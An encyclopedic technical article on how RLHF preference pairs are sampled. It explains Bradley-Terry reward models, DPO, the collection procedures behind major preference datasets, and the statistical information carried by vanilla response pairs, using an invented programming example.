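# Uniform vanilla sampling of response pairs as the default in academic RLHF

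## What a response pair is and what uniform vanilla sampling means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for adjusting a language model, after its initial training on large amounts of text, so that it gives answers people prefer. A person, called the labeler, reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. Thousands of these judgments then guide further training. One reason to use comparisons is that they are often easier to collect than expert-written answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues observed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

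A language model can produce an enormous number of responses to one prompt, but a labeler compares only two at a time, so someone has to choose which two. Academic researchers mostly do the simplest thing, which is to run one model twice on the prompt and show the labeler both responses, without any further selection. One name for this is uniform vanilla sampling, though different papers use "uniform" and "vanilla" to describe different procedures.

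### From a prompt to a labeled pair

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt usually produce different responses. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy. The notation $\pi(y \mid x)$ means the probability that policy $\pi$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.

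As a running example, take a prompt in which a programmer asks why a loop in some code never ends, and suppose that the model's answers come in three types. Type A, with probability 0.70, rewrites the loop and explains nothing. Type B, with probability 0.25, lists common causes of endless loops. Type C, with probability 0.05, points to the faulty line and explains the mistake. (The numbers are invented.)

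*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the standard RLHF pipeline in three stages. Developers first train the model on examples of good responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT model then generates responses, people compare them, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the comparisons. Finally, developers optimize the policy against the reward model while keeping it close to a fixed reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the SFT model. In production, developers rarely run the pipeline only once, because they keep updating the preference data and reward models.

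RLHF uses response pairs in the reward-modeling stage. Rafailov and colleagues write a pair as $(y_1, y_2) \sim \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$, meaning that both responses are sampled from the SFT model given the same prompt $x$. The response that the labeler chooses is $y_w$, for winner, and the other is $y_l$, for loser. The triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ is one labeled pair, which records the labeler's choice but not how close the choice was. A preference dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is a list of such triples.

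Human labels are expensive, so many experiments replace the human labeler with an already trained reward model, known as an oracle reward model. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a different way of generating pairs, used a reward model with 8 billion parameters to choose the winner of every pair.

### From comparisons to a reward

A list of winners and losers does not yet give anybody a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r^*(x, y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

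$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x, y_1) - r^*(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. With a gap of 0, each response wins half the time. The response with the higher reward wins about 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and about 95% with a gap of 3. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the gap, so comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

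People violate this assumption. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that preferences drift during labeling, depend on framing, and can be circular for complex material, with one answer beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first. Assigning each answer a single score cannot represent circular preferences. Much of the theory about pair sampling still uses the Bradley-Terry model.

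Fitting a reward model $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters, means looking for the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. This is maximum-likelihood estimation, and in practice developers minimize the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big) \Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the dataset. A pair has a loss of 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner one unit above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one unit below. Training lowers the loss by raising the scores of winners relative to losers, with the largest adjustments coming from pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

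### From a reward to a policy

The last stage changes the policy itself. Developers look for the policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution from which prompts come. The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, the policy could wander off to responses unlike anything in the comparisons, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

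This problem has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to one. In the programming example, if types A and B have a reward of 0 and type C has a reward of 1, the probability of a type C answer rises from 0.05 to 0.28 with $\beta = 0.5$ and to above 0.99 with $\beta = 0.1$.

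Computing $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible response, so developers have traditionally approximated the solution with a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). Feng and colleagues note that PPO keeps four networks in memory at once: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a network that estimates value.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They took the logarithm of the exact solution and solved for the reward:

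$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Any policy has one, since it only takes the two probabilities to compute it. Putting it into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

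$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)\big) \Big]$$

DPO trains the policy to predict the labels, and the prediction depends on how much the policy has raised or lowered each response's probability relative to the reference. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Feng and colleagues used, even a modest preference requires large shifts in probability. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the implicit reward gap is only about 0.14 and the predicted chance of a win is about 53%.

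Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The size of the update is proportional to $\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_w)\big)$, which is near 1 when the implicit reward strongly favors the loser and near 0 when it strongly favors the winner. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair gets a weight of one half. The probability of a response that appears in no pair changes only as a side effect of changes to other responses.

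### The sampling distribution

All of these losses average over pairs, so it matters which pairs are there. The rule that decides is the sampling distribution, $\mu(y_a, y_b \mid x)$: the probability that the labeler sees responses $y_a$ and $y_b$ to prompt $x$. With unlimited data, the reward-model loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; (y_a, y_b) \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)} \Big[ -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big) \Big]$$

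The term inside the brackets is the same whatever the sampling rule. Changing $\mu$ changes how much each possible comparison counts.

Vanilla sampling is the special case of two independent draws from one policy, with no selection afterwards:

$$\mu(y_a, y_b \mid x) = \pi(y_a \mid x)\, \pi(y_b \mid x)$$

Theorists build this rule into their definitions. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) treats a data point as the product of a prompt distribution, a response policy used twice, and a preference distribution. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) works with a finite list of responses in which the pair $(i, j)$ has probability $\mu_i \mu_j$, and describes this as the common regime, though it drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026) also starts from two independent draws from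 the same distribution.

There are many other rules for choosing pairs. Best-and-worst-of-N generates N responses, scores them, and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Active selection uses a model's uncertainty or its predicted rewards to decide which pairs to label. Feng and colleagues write, "In academic papers, uniform vanilla sampling is the most commonly used approach". They make this claim in their review of related work and give no count of papers, so it is best read as the judgment of specialists. They also want to replace the practice, arguing that vanilla pairs misalign DPO's updates with the objective it is supposed to serve.

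"Vanilla" does not specify which policy generates the two responses. Feng and colleagues sample both from the current policy $\pi_\theta$ and credit the scheme to Rafailov and colleagues. But Rafailov and colleagues' outline of DPO samples both from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) use "vanilla DPO" in this sense in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*. They call sampling from $\pi_\theta$ "on-policy DPO" and run it as a separate baseline. Data is on-policy if it comes from the model currently being trained and off-policy otherwise.

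The two usages are equivalent at the start of training, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference. They differ once the policy has changed and researchers collect new pairs, either after each round of training (iterative DPO) or at every training step (online DPO). Two papers can then both report "vanilla" baselines trained on quite different text.

### What "uniform" refers to

Feng and colleagues do not define "uniform", but elsewhere they write of "uniform sampling from the current policy", which suggests the word means only that all draws are treated the same. It cannot mean that all responses are equally likely, because a policy gives some responses far more probability than others.

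The programming example shows how far apart those two readings are. Draw 1,000 vanilla pairs from the model that answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and compare them with 1,000 pairs from a sampler that gives each type the same chance:

| Types in the pair | Chance under vanilla sampling | Vanilla pairs per 1,000 | Equal-chance pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the same | 0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.555 | 555 | 333 |
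| A and B | 2 × 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.35 | 350 | 222 |
| A and C | 2 × 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.07 | 70 | 222 |
| B and C | 2 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 25 | 222 |

Fewer than 10% of the vanilla pairs contain a type C answer, including the two or three in which both answers are type C. More than half would if each type were equally likely. Another 490 of the vanilla pairs compare two type A answers. Those labels can still be useful, since two rewrites of a loop can differ in whether they work, but they cannot show that a labeler would have preferred the explanation. The vanilla pairs therefore have poor coverage, the general term for how well the sampled responses include those that a good policy would give.

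Shi and colleagues use "uniform" to mean the equal-chance sampler. They define DPO-Unif as DPO in which both responses come from the uniform distribution over the whole response set. This makes sense in their theoretical setting, a table with one adjustable parameter per response. It is impractical for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible sequences of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. For real models, Shi and colleagues replace the equal weights with a weighting derived from the policy, which they call a posterior, so that both vanilla DPO and on-policy DPO count as DPO-Unif. However, their convergence theorems concern the version with equal weights.

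Experimenters who compare ways of choosing pairs use "uniformly at random" for yet another step, the pick from a response pool that already exists. In the online DPO experiments of Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the current policy generates several candidates per prompt and the baseline picks pairs from them at random. For a single pair this is vanilla sampling by a longer route: two random picks from a batch of independent draws have the same distribution as two fresh draws. (Several pairs from one batch can share a response, which fresh draws would not.)

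The equivalence fails when the pool mixes models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) fills its pool with one response from each of 30 language models, and its random baseline gives each of the 435 possible pairs the same chance. The two responses always come from different models, so they are not two draws from a single policy. If 10 of the 30 models gave a type C answer, 56% of the random pairs would contain one. That percentage depends on which models are in the pool, so a result about "random" pairs from such a pool is weak evidence about two draws from one model.

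Prompts can also be sampled uniformly. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) observe that most practical implementations pick prompts uniformly at random from a given collection, then generate a pair of responses to each from the SFT policy. Their formal "Uniform Learner" also picks prompts uniformly, but it may choose the two responses in any way. Their lower bound on how badly such a learner can do therefore shows the risk of sampling prompts uniformly, and it holds even if every response pair is chosen carefully.

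## How preference datasets have been collected, and why vanilla sampling is common

Feng and colleagues treat vanilla sampling as the default, and Shi and colleagues call the uniform sampler "the commonly used one". Neither group gives a count, so we can test their impressions against how researchers say they collected their pairs. Researchers who generate new pairs for an experiment often sample twice from one policy. But many papers train on public datasets collected by others, and these mix vanilla pairs with human-written text, with responses that a reward model had already selected, and with pairs from two different models.

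### From selected clips to plain samples

RLHF for language models grew out of work that selected which pairs people would compare. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's judgments of pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. To choose the pairs, they trained three reward predictors, each on a different resampling of the labels collected so far. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, used each predictor to estimate which clip a person would prefer, and showed people the pairs on which the estimates varied most. If the predictors disagree about a pair, at least one is wrong, so labeling that pair should improve the ensemble.

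It was unclear whether selecting pairs by disagreement helped. Christiano and colleagues reran their experiments with pairs picked uniformly at random, averaging five runs per robot task and three per Atari game, with simulated labels. They concluded that selection made performance worse in some tasks. They called their disagreement measure a crude approximation and would ideally have chosen pairs by the expected value of the information in each label. Keeping the clips up to date mattered more clearly in these experiments than choosing among them. When all the clips came from the beginning of training, the predictors learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies went on forever.

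Two years later, several of the same researchers applied the method to language models and left the selection out. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, drew four independent responses from one policy and asked a labeler to pick the best. Their reward model assumes that the labeler picks response $b$ with probability

$$P(b \mid x, y_0, \ldots, y_3) = \frac{e^{\,r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{\,r(x, y_i)}}$$

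With two responses instead of four, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The procedure is therefore vanilla sampling with more responses to choose from. Ziegler and colleagues filtered responses only by format, not by quality. For example, they discarded story continuations that had no period between the 16th and 24th tokens, so that labelers would not see text cut off mid-sentence.

They also sampled at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. They used 0.7 for continuing stories and summarizing Reddit posts, and 0.5 for summarizing news articles. Definitions of vanilla sampling rarely mention temperature, but it can change the pairs a lot. In the programming example, suppose the first token determines which type of answer follows. A temperature of 0.7 would then cut the probability of a type C answer from 0.05 to about 0.02, and the share of pairs containing one from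 nearly 10% to under 4%.

Responses from a single policy tend to be similar, which makes them hard to judge. Ziegler and colleagues mention this as a source of disagreement in their data. On four-way comparisons for two of their tasks, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with their hired labelers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on the other.

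Ziegler and colleagues knew about alternatives to plain sampling. In discussing future work, they point out that researchers have studied active learning (choosing which examples to label) extensively for data collected in batches, and that any such method would apply to their reward model, with the policy supplying the unlabeled responses. They had no evidence that plain samples were better. They were trying to get a complicated system to work and left selection for later.

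Even their data did not come purely from vanilla sampling. In some experiments they kept collecting labels while the policy trained. To track progress, they had labelers compare two responses from the original model with two from the current one, and they added these comparisons to the reward model's training set.

### Datasets with several kinds of pair

OpenAI's next summarization project moved much further from vanilla sampling, and without much of a plan. The researchers behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) say that they had no systematic scheme for deciding which policies to sample from, and picked "what seemed best at the time in the spirit of exploratory research". They trained a series of reward models and policies, and each new policy became a possible source of summaries for the next batch. They list the sources of every comparison behind their final reward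 models, and the list adds up as follows:

| What the labeler compared | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A human-written summary and a model's summary | 28,242 | 44% |
| Two summaries from the same policy | 26,831 | 41% |
| Summaries from two different policies | 9,636 | 15% |
| Total | 64,709 | 100% |

The same-policy row includes 383 comparisons in which each summary was the highest-scoring of 128 samples. The other 26,448 are vanilla pairs, about two thirds from supervised models and one third from models trained with PPO. Vanilla pairs make up a large part of the mixture, but less than half.

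Labelers' standards can drift over a long project, so the researchers included comparisons with human-written summaries in most batches and checked whether labelers kept preferring the human summaries at the same rate. These pairs were also easier to judge. The researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised model's summary with the human one, and about 65% of the time when comparing two high-temperature samples from one PPO-trained policy.

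*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, collected comparisons differently. Labelers ranked between 4 and 9 responses to a prompt, and every pair in the ranking became a training comparison. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. The researchers said they used rankings to collect comparisons faster. Most of the responses came from supervised policies, and some came from PPO policies. When all the responses to a prompt came from one policy, every pair was a vanilla pair.

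The pairs from one ranking are not independent, however. Each response appears in $K-1$ of them, up to eight. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass because it trained on the same responses repeatedly. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also saved computation, since the reward model needed only one forward pass per response. The overfitting suggests that 36 pairs from one ranking carry less information than 36 fresh pairs.

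Academics have widely used Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with models and saw two responses at each turn, from either the same model or two different ones. They picked the more helpful response or, when trying to provoke bad behavior, the more harmful one. The conversation continued from the chosen response, so later prompts depended on earlier choices.

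The data has three parts:

- The base part holds 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. All the responses came from one model with 52 billion parameters, before any RLHF. These are vanilla pairs.
- Another 54,000 comparisons, nearly all about helpfulness, came from rejection sampling. Here the system draws several responses, usually 16, and shows only the one that a reward model scores highest.
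- The remaining 22,000 came from RLHF-trained models, which Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. It often ran several at once, partly to compare them and partly in the hope of more diverse data.

By these counts, about 53% of the comparisons come from the vanilla part. Anthropic also dropped every comparison in which the worker chose the weakest available preference. Workers presumably chose it more often when the responses were close in quality, so even the vanilla part probably contains a smaller share of near-ties than randomly drawn pairs would.

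### What happens when researchers reuse a dataset

Feng and colleagues say that many studies use existing preference datasets and that collecting effective data has received less attention. Researchers who download a dataset don't choose how its responses were sampled, because its creators already did.

*Leftover Lunch* (2023), which proposes a training method for fixed datasets, is a typical case. Its main experiment uses 170,000 conversations from the Anthropic data, each with one response that people labeled good and one they labeled bad. The reference policy is a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. LLaMA wrote none of the responses, so even the pairs that were vanilla for Anthropic's model are off-policy for LLaMA.

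This matters for DPO because its original description assumes that the pairs come from the reference policy. To deal with the mismatch when the SFT model behind a public dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune another model on the dataset's winning responses and use it as the reference. This raises the probability that the reference gives to the winning responses, but the reference still did not generate the pairs, and the fine-tuning never uses the losing responses.

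Feng and colleagues build their reference policy the same way, using the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. For the comparisons, they keep only the dataset's prompts and generate new responses. Two papers can therefore both report results "on HH-RLHF" even though one uses Anthropic's response pairs and the other uses pairs generated by its own policy.

### Datasets from many models

Several newer public datasets sample responses from multiple models instead of one policy. According to Melikidze and colleagues, UltraFeedback, Magpie and Nectar share a pattern in which a pool of language models answers each prompt, a judge (usually another language model) scores or ranks the answers, and a fixed rule uses the results to pick a winner and a loser. Developers have trained open models such as Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 on this kind of data.

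UltraFeedback picks four responses at random from the pool, and the judge scores them. The best becomes the winner, and one of the other three, also picked at random, becomes the loser. Only the three pairs that contain the best response can enter the dataset, whereas InstructGPT's procedure would have kept all six possible pairs.

The UltraFeedback rule widens the reward gap moderately, and much less than a rule that deliberately picks extremes. Suppose, for illustration, that the rewards of candidate responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Two random candidates would then differ by 1.1 on average. The UltraFeedback rule would raise the average gap to 1.4, and pairing the best and worst of 8 candidates would raise it to 2.8.

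A dataset can include responses from several models without selecting which pairs to compare. *HRLAIF* (2024), a study of training with AI feedback, collected nine responses per prompt for ranking: one from the SFT model, four from similar models, and four from others, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. No pair can contain two responses from the SFT model, because it supplied only one. But the mixture is the same for every prompt, and nobody picks pairs for how informative they look. It makes sense to call this sampling unselective and to reserve "vanilla" for pairs in which both responses come from one policy.

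Developers of some recent open models use a cheaper method that needs no judge. They take one response from a large model and one from a small model of the same family, and assume that the large model's response is better. Melikidze and colleagues reproduce this approach, known as delta learning, with the 32-billion and 0.6-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, and say it contributed to the training of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. Nobody compares the two responses, so the preference label records only which model wrote each one.

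### How well the claim holds up

The clearest case of vanilla sampling in recent work is online DPO. In the version of Guo and colleagues (2024), as Feng and colleagues describe it, both responses come from the current policy. The collection procedures compare as follows:

| Data | Responses per prompt | Source of the responses | How pairs arise | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Not applicable (video clips) | The agent in training | Greatest disagreement among three predictors | Active selection |
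| Ziegler and colleagues | 4 | Almost always one policy | Labeler picks the best of four | Vanilla, with four options |
| OpenAI summaries | 2 | People and many policies | Researchers' choice, batch by batch | 41% vanilla |
| InstructGPT | 4 to 9 | Mostly SFT policies | Every pair in the ranking | Unselective, partly vanilla |
| HH-RLHF, base part | 2 | One model | As drawn | Vanilla |
| HH-RLHF, other parts | 2 | Rejection sampling or RLHF models | As shown in the chat | Mixed |
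| UltraFeedback | 4 | Pool of models | Best with a random other | Selective |
| *HRLAIF* | 9 | SFT model and others | From a ranking | Unselective |
| Delta learning | 2 | A large and a small model | Large model's response wins | Neither, and unlabeled |
| Online DPO | 2 | Current policy | As drawn | Vanilla |

These are prominent projects, several from large companies, so they cannot show what a typical academic paper does. Counting the papers that use vanilla sampling would be difficult, because it is unclear how to classify a paper that trains on HH-RLHF, where roughly half of the comparisons are vanilla and none come from the paper's own model. If such papers are excluded, Feng and colleagues' claim applies only to researchers who generate their own pairs. This narrower claim is more plausible, although Feng and colleagues cite several exceptions to it, such as Xie and colleagues (2024),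 who pair a response from the current policy with one from the reference.

### Why vanilla sampling persists

Cost is an obvious reason. Feng and colleagues compare the cost per preference pair of five ways of generating pairs, counting a vanilla response as one unit of generation:

| Method | Generation cost | Annotation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 2 | 2 |
| One response from the current policy, one from the reference | 2 | 2 |
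| PILAF | 3 | 2 |
| Best-and-worst-of-8, chosen by DPO's implicit reward | 8 | 2 |
| Best-and-worst-of-8, chosen by the oracle | 8 | 8 |

PILAF's generation figure is the average of two equally likely cases. In the first, it draws two ordinary responses from the current policy, which counts as 2. In the second, it combines the outputs of the current policy and the reference at every token, so each response requires running two models and the pair counts as 4. The average is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(4) = 3$. The annotation column shows how many responses the labeler has to assess. When the oracle chooses the best and worst of eight, it has to score all eight.

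This table explains the popularity of vanilla sampling better in some settings than in others, though Feng and colleagues do not offer it as an explanation. If people do the labeling, their time is probably the main expense, and six extra responses from a language model add little. Only the last row would then look expensive. With an oracle reward model, labels cost almost nothing, so generation takes up more of the budget, and a method that quadruples generation is harder to justify.

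Cheap labels also weaken the case for selection in general, since its purpose is to reduce the number of labels needed. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues calculated that about 5,000 labels for an Atari game took five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. This would not apply to a task that requires, say, a doctor or a lawyer to read two long answers.

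Vanilla sampling is also common because it can be used from the start, whereas best-and-worst-of-N needs scores and active selection needs a model with meaningful uncertainty estimates. For the OpenAI summarization data, researchers trained the earliest reward model on 10,790 labels, half from vanilla pairs and half from comparisons with human-written summaries. They only afterwards used it to pick the best of eight samples for later batches. Anthropic likewise trained the reward model for its rejection sampling on the base data.

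DPO's implicit reward doesn't help at first either, because it starts at zero for every response. Feng and colleagues note that PILAF reduces to vanilla sampling in the first round for the same reason, so they compare the methods starting from the second round. A project with one round of labeling gains nothing from any method that depends on the difference between the policy and the reference. It could use someone else's reward model to choose pairs, but the data would then reflect that model's scores as well as the labelers' preferences.

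*LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several people with different preferences, gives simplicity as a reason for uniform sampling. It uses control tasks, not language models, and picks pairs of behavior segments uniformly by default. Drawing ten times as many candidate pairs and keeping those about which the model was most uncertain gave a modest gain. The paper reports that uniform sampling achieved most of the performance without uncertainty estimates, a pool of candidates or extra runs of the model. How much behavior each pair covered mattered more than which pairs were chosen.

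Keeping data collection separate from training also makes a project easier to manage. Ziegler and colleagues complained about their online experiments, in which they gathered labels, retrained the reward model and updated the policy at the same time. A bug in any part stopped everything, and it was hard to debug one part on its own. By the time they identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. They recommended collecting data in batches instead. Their complaint was about when labels were collected, not how pairs were selected, but a method that chooses new pairs after every few labels would probably run into the same difficulties. With vanilla sampling, a researcher can generate all the pairs for a round in advance and send them to labelers together.

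The code that Ziegler and colleagues released handles only the simpler case, where all the data comes from the original model. Anyone who built on it would have started from fixed data and had to add selection themselves. It is hard to say how much this influenced later work.

Finally, vanilla pairs are a convenient baseline. Feng and colleagues had to include them to show that PILAF was an improvement, and the next group with a new sampler will probably do the same. Some of the apparent popularity of vanilla sampling may therefore come from papers that propose alternatives to it.

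## Statistical theory: what vanilla pairs tell a reward model

In the programming example, vanilla pairs seldom contain a type C answer. Under some standard assumptions, a reward model can still learn the correct reward for type C with enough labels, but its estimate for type C stays noisy long after it has learned how A compares with B.

### With unlimited labels

Suppose a labeler prefers $y_a$ to $y_b$ with probability $p$, and the reward model predicts probability $q$. The average loss on this pair is

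$$-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

$H(p)$ is the randomness in the label itself, which no reward model can remove. The KL term is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model with the true reward differences predicts $q = p$ for every pair, so it minimizes the loss on every pair. Changing the sampling distribution changes the weight of each pair in the average, but the true reward differences still minimize the loss. Feng and colleagues derive the same result from the gradient of the loss, where each pair's contribution is proportional to $\sigma(\text{true gap}) - \sigma(\text{predicted gap})$, which is zero at the true reward under any sampler.

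The argument holds only if the Bradley-Terry model is true and the reward model is flexible enough to represent the true reward. Otherwise, the limit can depend on which pairs people label. Suppose types A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 3, but the reward model must give B and C the same score. The best-fitting score makes the predicted win rate against A equal to the average win rate against A in the data. Vanilla pairs contain five A-B comparisons for every A-C comparison, so the score converges to 1.20 as the data grows. If A-B and A-C pairs were equally common, it would converge to 1.67.

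Finally, the comparisons have to link all the responses. If nobody compares one group of responses with another, adding 10 to every reward in one group changes none of the predictions. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, a 2026 survey, represents items as points in a graph and comparisons as lines between them, and states that if the graph is connected, fixing one constant determines all the rewards. Vanilla sampling satisfies this condition in principle, because a language model gives every response some probability. But software often discards unlikely tokens before sampling. If the first token determines the type of answer, and the software keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%, type C never appears.

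Real preference datasets rarely link responses directly, since most prompts have only a few labeled responses. Reward models still learn from these datasets because they use the same parameters for every response. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) shows that shared parameters can make rewards identifiable even when the comparison graph is disconnected. For example, a reward model might learn from other prompts that people like explanations and apply this to a type C answer that nobody has labeled. It will do so correctly only if it generalizes well, which is an assumption of the consistency argument.

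### With a limited number of labels

With few labels, the reward estimate for a rare response can fail completely. Type C answers seldom appear, and they beat type A 95% of the time and type B 88% of the time, so in 100 vanilla pairs there is a 53% chance that type C never loses. When an answer has won all its comparisons, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its reward is infinite (*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, 2021). The chance that type C never loses would be 2% in 100 pairs if each type were equally likely, and it is 0.2% in 1,000 vanilla pairs.

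In general, finite estimates exist only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other item, a 1957 result by Ford that *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) restates. In practice, developers stop training before any score becomes infinite, so a reward model would probably just overrate an undefeated answer.

Once there are enough labels for finite estimates, the question is how accurate they are. Start with one pair and write $\Delta$ for its reward gap. The second derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ measures how sharply the loss rises as the predicted gap moves away from the truth, and it equals

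$$\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta) = p(1-p)$$

This is also the variance of the label, if we write 1 for a win by $y_a$ and 0 for a loss. It is highest, at 0.25, when the labeler is equally likely to choose either response.

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the reward model, and the gap depends on them through the difference in reward gradients:

$$g = \nabla_\theta r^*(x, y_a) - \nabla_\theta r^*(x, y_b)$$

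By the chain rule, the information in one pair is $p(1-p)\,g g^\top$. (A further term comes from the curvature of the reward model, but it averages to zero at the true reward.) Averaging over the sampling distribution gives the information matrix

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; (y_a, y_b) \sim \mu}\big[\, p(1-p)\; g g^\top \big]$$

With $n$ labels, the errors in the estimated parameters are approximately normal with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}/n$. This is Feng and colleagues' lemma for a general sampler, in the case where all prompts have equal weight. They assume that the reward model can represent the true reward, that its first two derivatives are bounded and smooth, and that $\Sigma$ is invertible. They also assume, rather than prove, that the estimate converges to the true parameters. These are textbook conditions, but the formula is a rough guide for a network with billions of parameters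 and perhaps 100,000 labels, which is far from the textbook case.

A pair is therefore informative if the label is hard to predict and the two responses affect the parameters differently. Feng and colleagues point out that these requirements can conflict. If two answers are nearly identical, their rewards are almost the same and the label is close to a coin flip, but $g$ is close to zero, so the label provides almost no information. Two very different answers have a large $g$, but the label is easy to predict if one is clearly better. The best pair would be two answers that are about equally good for different reasons.

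If responses differ only in one feature whose weight is unknown, $g$ is proportional to the reward gap $\Delta$, and the information in a pair is proportional to $\Delta^2 \sigma(\Delta)\sigma(-\Delta)$. This peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. Always choosing the pairs with the smallest gaps would work badly in this case, because the responses in those pairs hardly differ.

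### The programming example with rewards

To apply this to types A, B and C, treat every answer of a given type as having the same reward: 0, 1 or 3. Comparing two answers of the same type then gives no information about these rewards, which removes 555 of the 1,000 vanilla pairs. The rest contribute as follows:

| Pair | Reward gap | Label variance | Vanilla pairs per 1,000 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
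| A and B | 1 | 0.197 | 350 | 69 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.045 | 70 | 3 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.105 | 25 | 3 |

Nearly all the information concerns A and B, because type C is rare and its labels are predictable when it does appear.

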